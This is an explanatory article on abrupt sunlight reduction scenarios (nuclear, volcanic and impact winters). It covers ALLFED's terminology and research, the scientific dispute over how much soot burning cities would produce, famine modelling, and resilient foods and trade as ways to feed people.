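# Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios (ASRS)

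## What the term means and where it came from

An abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS) is a sudden catastrophe that puts so much soot or sulfate into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the rain clouds, that sunlight, temperature and rainfall decrease worldwide for years. Three kinds of event could cause one: a nuclear war that sets many cities on fire, a very large volcanic eruption, and the impact of a large asteroid or comet. The cold that follows is called nuclear winter, volcanic winter or impact winter, and scientists were studying all three long before the term ASRS existed. Most of the danger to people comes from food shortages, because harvests would fail in many countries at once and the world stores only a few months of food.

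The common name comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit research group whose researchers openly describe it as a label they apply. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) classifies a subset of the most extreme food catastrophes under it. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) wrote "We label these abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios" and then listed the same three causes. The category is therefore defined by a planning problem, and climate science is used to determine which events belong in it.

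Neither definition sets a minimum amount of soot or a minimum loss of light. Both papers use a severe case, a modelled nuclear winter in which 150 million tonnes of soot (150 teragrams, or Tg) reach the stratosphere. Rivers and colleagues describe this as a worst-case plausible shock from nuclear war. A smaller nuclear exchange would cause a milder "nuclear autumn", in which, according to Pham and colleagues, millions would probably still starve. A figure from one paper may therefore not apply to another that assumes a disaster of a different size.

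### Why three disasters share one name

Haze from burning cities would affect a wheat field in much the same way as haze from a volcano. Rain cannot wash the particles out at that height, so they stay up for years, and the crop loses light, warmth and water at the same time. In *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries*, Throup, García Martínez and colleagues (2021) called the loss of a key input to agriculture the common denominator of the scenarios. They concluded that people could respond to all of them in the same way, with food made from energy sources other than the sun, such as wood, crop waste and fossil fuels. One set of preparations would then serve against three disasters, making the cost easier to justify.

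The grouping also assumes that most industry would survive. The haze would spread over the whole planet, but bombs, lava and asteroids destroy particular places, so most of the world's factories and power stations would still be standing. In *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled*, Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier work on these catastrophes had assumed industry would keep working, which would let people stay roughly where they live now. A good part of ALLFED's plan depends on this assumption. The measures Rivers and colleagues modelled include 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, paper mills refitted to make sugar, and new plants that grow protein on natural gas.

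The assumption looks reasonable for an eruption or an impact, but less reasonable for a nuclear war, which ALLFED's researchers consider by far the most likely of the three causes. The 150 Tg case assumes a war between Russia and the United States with 4,400 detonations over cities. The model used by Rivers and colleagues leaves out the collapse of financial systems, the loss of trade in fertilizer and seeds, and the freezing of water pipes, and they say their analysis can be read as a best-case response.

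The three winters are not interchangeable. Soot from city firestorms rises higher than the haze from a comparable eruption, which Rivers and colleagues say is why a nuclear winter could last 10 to 15 years. Pham and colleagues, who also used a nuclear winter model, thought their results applied to a volcanic winter only "to some extent". A food plan that works for a nuclear winter should probably work for a volcanic one too, since the nuclear winter would be longer and colder.

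### From "sun-blocking" to "sunlight reduction"

The idea began in 2011, when the engineer David Denkenberger read *Fungi and Sustainability*, a paper that offered the consolation that if humans went extinct, fungi would restore the planet and perhaps prepare it for a later intelligent species. According to ALLFED's *Our History*, he wondered whether humans could eat the mushrooms and survive instead. He and Joshua Pearce, another engineer, turned the question into a book, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014).

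The book covers eight catastrophes. Five ruin crops without reducing sunlight: abrupt climate change, and unusually virulent weeds, pests, bacteria or plant diseases. The other three, a volcanic eruption, an asteroid or comet impact, and nuclear winter, are the scenarios later called ASRS. Denkenberger and Pearce considered only what was technically possible and assumed worldwide cooperation. They called their remedies "alternative foods".

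That vocabulary lasted for years. Denkenberger and his co-authors wrote of "sun-blocking scenarios" in 2017, and the abstract of *Food Without Sun* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) opens with ways that something could block the sun. *Potential of microbial electrosynthesis for contributing to food production using CO2* (García Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 30 May 2021) still referred to a "sun-blocking" catastrophe and "alternative" foods. The new wording was in print by 20 October 2021, when *Synthetic fat from petroleum as a resilient food for global catastrophes* (García Martínez, Alvarado and Denkenberger) used "abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios". There may be an earlier use, but if the team changed its terms all at once, it would date from between these two papers. Pham and colleagues had used the abbreviation ASRS in print by January 2022.

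The team seems to have changed its terms gradually. Throup and colleagues, in a version dated November 2021, used "abrupt sunlight reduction catastrophe" and at one point "resilient alternative foods", which combines the new adjective with the old one. ALLFED also added the new terms to older material. In its review of the year, ALLFED (2021) reprinted the abstract of the May paper with "alternative" changed to "resilient", which produced the phrase "an resilient food source". The group's website now also tags papers from the 2010s with "Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario", so the tags don't show when the term was first used.

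Both changes improved the language. "Blocking" the sun overstates what happens, because Denkenberger and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that total darkness was unlikely and had considered a loss of about half the light. The change from "alternative" to "resilient" foods also slightly altered the subject. *Alternative foods as a solution to global food supply catastrophes*, an earlier paper, describes alternative foods in its abstract as those that use "non-solar energy inputs", such as mushrooms grown on trees. Pham and colleagues define resilient foods as any foods, production methods or interventions that would keep large amounts of food available through a global shock. This includes potatoes and wheat moved to a warmer latitude, although both need sun. They still use "alternative" for a subgroup made up of seaweed, sugar from wood and protein from single-celled organisms.

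### ALLFED and the others who use the term

Ray Taylor, who had worked on disaster preparedness as a medic in Madagascar, contacted Denkenberger after the book came out, and the two founded ALLFED in 2017. Its stated aims are to identify, pilot and prepare resilient foods, and to help governments and communities use them in a global food shock. By late 2020 ALLFED had more than 40 active members, paid and volunteer, in 14 countries. Its funders included Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor who had just joined its board, and Denkenberger, who had given half his income to the effort for five years.

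The papers that define ASRS, model it and propose foods for it come largely from people at ALLFED, which raises money by citing the problem those papers describe. Use of the concept by people outside ALLFED is therefore more informative than another paper from the same team. ALLFED's financial interest isn't evidence that the team is wrong, since people who think a risk is neglected tend to work on it.

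The term has some use outside ALLFED. Stan Pinsent of CEARCH, a charity evaluator that looks for promising causes to fund, published an *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* in October 2023, which the Effective Altruism Forum lists under the topic *Resilient food*. Reports on how the United States, Australia and Argentina might plan for an ASRS are less independent examples, because ALLFED (2023) counts them among "our reports". In 2021, García Martínez, Alvarado and Denkenberger could name only two other groups working on food without sunlight: a team at Pennsylvania State University working with the funder Open Philanthropy, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

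### Neighbouring labels

Researchers in this field use several other names for food catastrophes, and the boundaries between them are easy to lose.

A *multiple breadbasket failure* happens when several of the main farming regions have bad harvests at the same time. Throup and colleagues cite work that puts 56% of the world's wheat and maize and 73% of its soybeans in parts of the United States, Brazil, Europe, China, India, Indonesia and Australia. Droughts and heatwaves could cause such a failure, and global warming makes them more likely to coincide. The term applies whatever the cause, so it overlaps with ASRS. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* points out that an ASRS could itself produce a multiple breadbasket failure. A failure caused by ordinary weather is far milder, since food prices jump and poor people go hungry but farmers elsewhere still bring in a crop.

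In a *global catastrophic infrastructure loss*, electricity and industry fail but sunlight is unaffected. The cause could be a coordinated cyberattack, an extreme solar storm, or a pandemic that frightens workers away from power plants. Crops would still grow, but farmers would run out of fertilizer, pesticides and diesel. Jessica Mörsdorf and Denkenberger, whose study ALLFED summarised in its 2021 review, estimated that yields of the main staple crops would fall by 10–30% in the first year, while stocks of these supplies lasted, and by 34–43% once they were gone. The estimated losses reached 95% in parts of the industrialised world but were minimal in most African countries, where farmers already use few of these inputs. Factories would have to replace lost farm production after an ASRS, whereas farmers would have to grow food without industrial supplies after an infrastructure loss.

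*Global catastrophic food failure* is the widest of these terms. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* applies it to any massive and abrupt shock to the food system, whether from climate change, war, volcanoes, pandemics or something else, and ALLFED now uses it in its mission statement. It is unclear how large a shock must be to qualify. ALLFED's current list of catastrophes starts from events that could cut the world's calories by 5%, while in 2020 the group said it typically studied shortfalls of 10% or more.

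A nuclear war could put the world in two of these categories at once, as Denkenberger and colleagues described in 2017. Warheads that explode over cities start the fires that send up the soot. A warhead that explodes high above the ground releases an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable the electricity supply over a large part of a continent. Several such pulses around the world could destroy most of the grid, and the rest of industry would probably stop too, because extracting fossil fuels requires electricity. The researchers also noted that industry could collapse without a pulse if the loss of sunlight led countries to stop cooperating.

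To show the scale of the risk, they took a yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war of about 1%, supposed a further 1% chance that such a war would bring down both farming and industry, and arrived at 0.01% a year. Allowing for other routes to the same end, they put the total at roughly 1% for the century. The second 1% is a supposition with no data behind it, so the answer is best taken as an illustration. What the exercise does establish is how much changes once the factories are gone. Refitted paper mills and gas-fed protein drop out of the plan, and the authors found themselves calculating how much of the world's stored diesel it would take to move a billion people 4,000 kilometres to the forests, where they could live on leaves and on mushrooms grown in logs. (The answer was 18%.)

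### Prevention, response and resilience

Research on ASRS is part of the study of global catastrophic risks, which are events that could severely damage human well-being worldwide. It is closely related to the study of existential risks, which would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Researchers in both fields often sort protective measures into three layers of defense, a scheme García Martínez and colleagues credit to a 2020 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others. Prevention, such as an arms treaty, keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response limits it once it has begun, and resilience keeps the survivors' civilisation from collapsing. A plan to produce food under a darkened sky belongs to the last two layers, which are the ones ALLFED works on.

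ASRS researchers do not rank food responses above prevention. Rivers and colleagues call preventing a nuclear winter "unambiguously the best outcome". The case for working on food is mainly that it is more neglected. *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preventing nuclear war is not neglected, because people have worked on it for decades with billions of dollars a year in funding. Food after the event had received less attention, and in 2021 García Martínez, Alvarado and Denkenberger knew of no public response plan from the United Nations or any government. Nobody knows how to stop a very large eruption, so preparation is most of what can be done about that cause. These are reasons to think there is room for more work, but they do not establish that the work would succeed.

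In their 2014 book, Denkenberger and Pearce raised an objection to their own project: a credible plan to feed the survivors of a nuclear winter might weaken the motive to disarm, a problem economists call moral hazard. Mikhail Gorbachev had named nuclear winter among his reasons for cutting the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger and Pearce answered that a food plan would still reduce the total harm, because it also covers disasters over which people have little or no control. That holds only if the plan does not make war much more likely. Because nuclear war far outweighs the other two causes in ALLFED's estimates, even a modest increase in its likelihood would matter a lot.

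The link from mass famine to existential risk is weaker than the link from soot to famine. A reader of ALLFED's review of 2020 asked how its projects would lower the risk of extinction or of a collapse without recovery. ALLFED replied that it had no quantitative model of this and treated fewer deaths and less global instability as a good proxy.

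## From blocked sunlight to failed harvests

ALLFED's main studies of food after a catastrophe start from the 150 Tg nuclear war, which involves 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, each about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Rivers and colleagues take the war's effects on farming from a 2022 *Nature Food* study by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues. Xia's team ran a climate model, fed its output into crop and fishery models, and added up the food left in each country. Some of these steps are based on measurements, but others rest almost entirely on assumptions.

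### From warheads to soot

The scenario assumes that 4,400 warheads strike cities in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and that no two detonations overlap, so each one ignites fresh fuel. The world has enough weapons for this. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 9,615 deployable warheads in June 2025. It is less clear that anyone would aim 4,400 of them at cities. The largest baseline war in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review requested by the US Congress, has 2,000 warheads. The review says a country would probably fire about half its stockpile, and it calls for future scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets.

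Next, the burning cities have to produce firestorms, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising hot air that can carry smoke very high. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms in the Second World War, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the conditions that researchers have drawn from those fires: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings alight at once, light winds, and at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. It is unknown whether a modern city of concrete and steel would burn like wooden Hiroshima.

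Researchers estimate the soot by multiplication:

soot reaching the upper air = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share that escapes the rain

Only the first factor has been measured directly in wartime, at Hiroshima, where 13 square kilometres burned. For the fuel, Brian Toon and colleagues (2007) started from about 11 tonnes of burnable material per person and halved their estimates for developing countries. They assumed that rain would remove 20% of the smoke. No one has measured the smoke from burning buildings, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford University.

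Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot upward. Scientists have seen smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 climb into the stratosphere this way and stay there for months. Each event put up roughly 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the 150 Tg case requires an average of about 34,000 tonnes per warhead. Forest smoke is only about 2% soot, and burning cities should produce much sootier smoke, so the larger figure isn't absurd, but it is well outside anything observed.

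### Years of cold, darkness and drought

The climate science is firmer once the soot is in place, and the National Academies describe the ability to simulate the climate system as "relatively robust" compared with the rest of the chain. In Xia's 150 Tg run, the air over cropland cools by as much as 14.8°C within two years of the war, and the cold lasts more than ten years. For comparison, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. Sunlight over cropland falls by up to 130 watts per square metre, and rainfall also drops, especially in regions that depend on summer monsoons.

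Rivers and colleagues report that the same war lowers temperature by 16°C, sunlight by 85% and rainfall by 68% by the end of the second year. These figures are somewhat more severe than those in Xia's text. Xia's 130-watt drop in sunlight is about 75% on the scale of Xia's own chart, rather than 85%, although the two teams may have averaged over different months. Xia's team also simulated the 150 Tg war only once, so their result doesn't show how much chance variation in the weather matters.

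The soot would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere and speeding up the reactions that destroy ozone. Xu and colleagues used earlier simulations to study how this would change ultraviolet light at the ground. After the 150 Tg war, the soot shades the surface at first. As it clears, with up to 75% of the world's ozone gone, the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35 between the sixth and tenth years. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. The team estimated the effect on skin cancer, which is tiny compared with the famine. They left the harm to crops for later work, although it matters for any plan to move farming towards the equator.

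### From lost crops to famine

Xia's crop model covers maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. The combined output of these crops falls by around 90% three to four years after the war (ALLFED's papers give the figure as 89%). The team assumed that the output of all other crops would fall by the same percentage and that farmers would keep planting in the same places. They left out killing frosts, extra ultraviolet light, the loss of pollinators, and shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would probably make the harvest worse. They also left out greenhouses, hardier crops and resilient foods, which would help.

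Estimating deaths from harvests requires assumptions about how people would respond. In the model, all international food trade stops and people eat all stored food in the first year. Each country then gives a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and the rest get nothing. In the results below, half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. All shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010.

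| Soot | Warheads and yield | Deaths from the blasts | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million (4%) |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million (14%) |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion (21%) |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion (31%) |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion (37%) |
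| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion (80%) |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. Rivers and colleagues quote a 75% death rate for the largest war. That is close to the result of a variant in which people also eat all the food that households now throw away, which leaves 5.1 billion people without food.

Much of the hunger in the smaller wars comes from the assumption that trade stops. Xia's team calculated that if trade had stopped in 2010, with normal harvests, countries could have fed only 94.8% of their people. About 350 million would have been left without food, more than in the 5 Tg war, where switching animal feed to human food makes up for some of the loss. If the world shared its food equally, wasted none of it and ate all the grain now grown for animals, everyone could survive even the 47 Tg war. At 150 Tg, no amount of sharing would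 be enough, but below that level the number of deaths would depend heavily on what governments did.

### The dispute over the soot

Each of these results depends on how much soot researchers put into a climate model, and two groups of scientists disagree about how much is realistic. They have argued mostly about the smallest war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities.

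In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) simulated the effects of 5 Tg of soot entering the upper troposphere, the layer just below the stratosphere. In their simulation, the world cooled by up to about 1.25°C, global rainfall fell by about a tenth, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years. They argued that modern cities contain a lot of fuel, and that the strong subtropical sun would heat the smoke and lift it to heights where little can remove it.

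A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, simulated the fires instead of assuming a quantity of soot. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018), the fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could wash it out. Only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg went higher, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead started with 5 Tg in the upper troposphere, they got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. Both sides accept that 5 Tg at that height would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether the fires could put it there.

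Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 with several objections, which Hess summarises. The Los Alamos team had based its fuel load on a suburb of Atlanta. The critics calculated this load at 1.4 kilograms per square metre in the target area, far below the 40 needed for a firestorm. The team had also simulated dry air, so no clouds could form in the smoke column. Such clouds release heat as water condenses, and the heat pushes the smoke higher. The team had also stopped the simulation after 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for many hours.

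In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019), the Los Alamos team conceded that they had not produced a firestorm. They argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because the blast would knock down the many concrete buildings, and rubble tends to smoulder. When they repeated the simulation with much more fuel, the soot only doubled at 40 kilograms per square metre and rose about sixfold at 720, because a very dense fire runs short of oxygen. They defended the simulation's short duration by arguing that the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes from the first burst of burning. They also said that they had overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 by assuming that all the burned fuel became soot.

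This answers the objection about fuel better than the one about clouds. The team accepted that cloud formation needed more research and pointed out that clouds also bring rain, which removes soot. But such clouds helped carry the Canadian smoke of 2017 into the stratosphere, so leaving them out could change the answer.

A third study suggests that both groups could be right about the fires they modelled. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same war with different models. When fires burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the world's average climate did not change. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires like past firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier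 simulations. Toon estimates that the main Indian and Pakistani targets hold 126 to 945 kilograms per square metre, which would put most of them in the dangerous range if the estimates are right and the fuel burns.

Nobody has settled what this means for the 150 Tg war. If only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, as in the Los Alamos simulation, 150 Tg would shrink to about 9 Tg, between the two mildest cases in the table. This is only a rough guide, because 100-kiloton weapons would start far larger fires than 15-kiloton ones, and larger fires tend to push smoke higher. However, Hess reports that Jon Reisner's later simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago did not produce a firestorm either. The 150 Tg case is best treated as a severe possibility rather than a forecast of a war between Russia and the United States.

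### The National Academies' review and work since

The 2025 review did not side with either camp. Its committee did no modelling and did not give a climate outcome for any of its four war scenarios. It found the largest gaps in the first step, the fires and their smoke, and in the last, the response of ecosystems and societies. It also warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The National Academies therefore recommended comparison projects in which several teams would run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. According to CISAC, no US federal agency had set up a research programme on the subject by October 2026.

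Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that the split follows the scientists' employers. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it, and he thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping a nuclear first strike credible. Many of the university scientists also hope their findings will discourage a first strike, so both sides have a stake in the answer. The 2020 study doesn't fit this pattern very well, because scientists from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, helped write it and it found that cooling was possible. Measuring urban fuel and the smoke from burning buildings would do more to resolve the disagreement than examining motives.

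A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war may narrow the gap. It was still working in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and Ross expects the panel to report in 2027.

### Volcanoes and impacts

A volcanic winter depends on sulfur. Ash makes up much of what a large explosive eruption throws out, but most of it is heavy enough to settle within days or weeks. The lasting haze comes from sulfur dioxide, a gas that turns into droplets of sulfuric acid in the stratosphere. These sulfate droplets mainly reflect sunlight rather than absorbing it, so they do not heat up and rise as soot does, and most fall out within a few years. The volume of an eruption therefore does not reliably predict its effect on harvests. Mount St Helens spread ash across several American states in 1980 but released little sulfur and had no noticeable effect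 on global temperature. The Laki eruption in Iceland in 1783 produced mostly lava, yet its sulfur contributed to severe famines.

Tambora, which erupted in Indonesia in 1815, is the best observed case of a volcanic winter harming harvests in many countries. It cooled the world by roughly 0.7°C, and 1816 became known as "the year without a summer". Midsummer frosts killed crops in the eastern United States, and parts of northern Europe lost up to three quarters of their harvest. Farmers in New England sold livestock they could no longer feed, and people there ate fish they had previously refused. Tambora's cooling was mild compared with that of the modelled wars. The smallest war Xia modelled cools cropland by 1.5°C and the largest by 14.8°C, about twenty times the figure for Tambora, although the Tambora figure is an average for the whole world rather than for cropland. Tambora also can't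 show what would happen if nearly all harvests failed for several years in a row.

An asteroid or comet would throw up pulverised rock, along with sulfate if it struck sulfur-rich ground and soot if it set forests alight. The impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species, darkened the sky far more than any modelled war would. Impacts of that size are much rarer than the ones ALLFED includes in its estimates.

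### How likely each cause is

Rivers and colleagues put the yearly likelihood at about 1% for nuclear war, 0.01% for a supervolcano eruption and 0.0001% for a large impact, taking all three figures from earlier publications. Geologists can estimate the two natural rates by counting and dating eruption deposits and impact craters. But countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so any yearly figure for nuclear war depends on how someone judges the near misses since then, and Rivers and colleagues call theirs "more uncertain".

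None of these numbers is the probability of an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario. Supervolcanoes are usually defined by the volume of material they eject, so the 0.01% includes eruptions with too little sulfur to do much harm but leaves out smaller, sulfur-rich ones such as Tambora.

The gap is wider for nuclear war. A war might involve only a few warheads or mainly target military bases, and even burning cities might not send enough soot above the rain. Estimating the chance of nuclear winter, as CEARCH has done, means multiplying the 1% yearly chance of nuclear war by the chance that none of these things prevents a nuclear winter. If one nuclear war in ten caused a nuclear winter, the yearly chance would be 0.1%, still ten times the figure for a supervolcano, and if only one in a hundred did, the two would be equal.

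## Feeding people without normal harvests

Stored food would run out years before the sky cleared. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, estimate that the world's stocks would last about six months, and Pham and colleagues expect three to six months. ALLFED's researchers think storing enough food for a whole nuclear winter would cost far too much, so their plan depends on starting new production before the stocks are gone. The modelled war begins in May, when Northern Hemisphere stocks are near their lowest and the next harvest is still in the fields.

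Pham and colleagues divide the aftermath into three periods, each lasting roughly three to nine months, although the last could be longer. In the first, people would eat stored grain and the animals that farmers could no longer feed. In the second, potatoes would make up much of the diet while seaweed farms and sugar factories started up. In the third, people would also have grain from relocated fields and greenhouses, and protein from bacteria. If one source were late, people would go hungry until it was available.

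### Making existing food go further

The quickest response is to stop using crops for animal feed and biofuel. Livestock eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuel and other non-food uses take another 9%. A chicken needs about eight calories of feed for each calorie of meat, and beef cattle need more than 30. In a normal year, using all these crops as food would provide enough calories for about 4 billion more people. The maize that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 could have fed 600 million people.

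Redirecting feed and biofuel crops to people would provide less food if harvests were smaller. After a 90% crop loss, the same 45% share would be less than 5% of today's production, so much of the benefit would come from protecting grain already in storage. Markets might also react slowly. Rivers and colleagues assume that rising prices would redirect biofuel crops after six months and animal feed after twelve, and they think a faster change might need laws passed in advance. Many biofuel mandates currently require a fixed volume of fuel regardless of the harvest.

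Higher prices would also reduce waste. Rivers and colleagues assume that food prices triple and waste falls from 24–29% of production to 6–10%. Rationing would then spread stocks, early harvests and preserved meat over the coldest years.

### Growing and making new food

Farmers in the tropics could replace some of their maize and rice with crops that now grow in cooler places, such as potatoes, wheat, sugar beet and rapeseed. Rivers and colleagues assume that planting starts after two months and affects yields eight months later. They model the benefit by raising the surviving fraction of each country's harvest to the power of 0.8. This lifts output in the coldest year from 11% to 17% of normal, but leaves a country with no harvest at zero. They chose the exponent to produce that average gain, so it is a poor guide to the gain in any particular country. Farmers would also need a great deal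 of seed, some of which might have to come from grain otherwise needed for food.

Until recently, nobody had tested staple crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions. Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, grew wheat, canola (a type of rapeseed) and potatoes in growth chambers. In the tropical chamber, which was dim and kept at 18–20°C, wheat yielded 2.1–2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average, and canola and potatoes yielded close to their normal averages. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The team recovered some grain by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less. Crop models don't include this kind of failure, so they may overestimate cereal harvests in temperate countries. The tropical results come from three pots of wheat for each watering regime and single pots of canola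 and potato, but they support moving crops towards the equator.

Simple greenhouses made of wood and plastic sheeting would keep crops warmer. Rivers and colleagues assume that construction of 190 million hectares of greenhouses starts after two months. In 2019 the world had about 1.3 million hectares of food-producing greenhouses. An earlier ALLFED study estimated that greenhouses could meet about 30% of the world's food needs after the first year. Factories might not be able to make plastic film fast enough, and the film might block too much of the remaining light.

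Seaweed production could expand fastest. Some species tolerate cold, dim water, and a basic farm needs only ropes, buoys, anchors and boats. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie demand in less than a year. Rivers and colleagues limit seaweed to 10% of the diet because it contains a lot of iodine and many people digest it poorly. Reaching even 10% would mean building 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day, which would take 70,000 tonnes of rope daily, compared with the roughly 224 tonnes of synthetic rope the world made each day in 2016. Workers would also have to dry the seaweed in cold, humid weather.

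Wood and straw contain cellulose, which factories can break down into sugar. Paper mills already have much of the equipment. Rivers and colleagues assume that two thirds of the world's mills switch to sugar, with work starting after two months. Pham and colleagues expect substantial production about six months after the disaster. The sugar would be cheap, at an estimated $0.43–0.91 for a day's calories, but it contains no protein, fat or vitamins.

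Bacteria that feed on natural gas could provide the protein. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) describes a factory that pumps methane, oxygen and ammonia into a tank of water where the bacteria grow. Each gram of methane yields about 0.8 grams of bacteria, which the factory separates from the water and dries into a powder that is about 70% protein. The untreated powder contains enough nucleic acid to cause gout and kidney stones, so an adult could safely eat only about 234 kilocalories of it a day, but heat treatment can remove most of the nucleic acid. The paper estimates that, with round-the-clock construction, such factories could meet 7–11% of the world's protein needs after one year and all of them after 2.5 to 4.5 years.

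Mushrooms gave Denkenberger the original idea but now play a minor part. They need a lot of labour and energy per calorie, and Rivers and colleagues left them out of their model.

### How many people could eat

Rivers and colleagues put these measures into one model, which tracks the food that each country produces and stores during the 120 months after the war. They then use linear optimisation, a method for finding the best result within fixed limits, to decide when people should eat each food. The goal is to make the hungriest month as good as possible:

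share fed = the largest s for which food eaten in every month ≥ s × population × 2,100 kcal × days in the month

In the model, people can't eat food before it is produced or eat the same stocks twice. A result of 60% means that in the worst month 60% of people could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day and the rest would get nothing. The result without trade is an average of separate results for each country, weighted by population. The result with trade is calculated as if the world were a single country. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of people, using the 2020 population of 7.72 billion.

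| Food trade | Measures in place | Share fed | People fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 15% | 1.2 billion |
| No | Less waste, and feed and biofuel crops redirected after 6–12 months | 29% | 2.2 billion |
| No | The same, plus rationing | 37% | 2.9 billion |
| No | The same, plus people fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 3.9 billion |
| No | The same, plus resilient foods | 68% | 5.2 billion |
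| Yes | Less waste, and feed and biofuel crops redirected | 52% | 4.0 billion |
| Yes | The same, plus rationing and people fed first | 69% | 5.3 billion |
| Yes | The same, plus resilient foods | 109% | Everyone |

Without trade, managing ordinary food better adds 36 percentage points, and resilient foods add 17. The 36-point gain is partly due to a very bleak starting case, in which animals and biofuel plants get their usual share of crops as soon as 10% of people's minimum needs are met. The result also depends on using up every accessible stock. If countries held back their normal reserves, rationing would bring the share to 28% rather than 37%.

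Rationing also makes resilient foods more useful. Without rationing, they add 11 points instead of 17, presumably because too little stored food remains to last until the new foods reach full production. In Nigeria, where stocks are small and the harvest comes late in the year, the new foods arrive too late to prevent much of the starvation.

With trade, the contribution of resilient foods rises to 40 points, because warm countries can export their surplus to cold ones. Seaweed, relocated crops and greenhouses help most in the tropics, while cold countries depend more on sugar and bacterial protein.

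These percentages are best read as upper limits. Besides the financial collapse and lost fertilizer trade mentioned earlier, the model leaves out continuing conflict, riots, hoarding, mass migration and damage to power and transport. It also assumes that someone has already paid for research and pilot plants. Rivers and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether enough adaptation is possible "in principle". They conclude that people are unlikely to prevent a global famine if food trade breaks down, but plausibly could if trade continues and resilient foods spread on a huge scale. The model tests whether this is physically possible, but doesn't estimate how likely governments would be to succeed.

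### Trade and energy

Continued trade is probably the weakest assumption. Governments restricted food exports during the rice crisis of 2007–08, the early months of COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, all far smaller shocks than an ASRS. Rivers and colleagues expect widespread export bans unless countries make agreements beforehand. They also argue that countries able to produce more food would be more willing to sell it, so preparing resilient foods could help keep trade going.

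Even without export bans, many of today's exporters would have little left to sell. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans by cutting each country's exports in proportion to its loss of yield. After a 37 Tg war, most countries lost 50–100% of their food imports. Harvests in the United States, Canada and Russia fell so far that Australia was the only major wheat exporter left. At 150 Tg, imports almost stopped for most countries.

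Jehn and colleagues left out price changes and didn't let countries find new trading partners, so actual trade could adapt better than in their model, or export bans could disrupt it more. They also left out resilient foods. Even so, their results show that keeping today's trade routes open wouldn't be enough to reach the 109% in the table. Countries would have to start trading foods that they don't yet produce at the scale needed.

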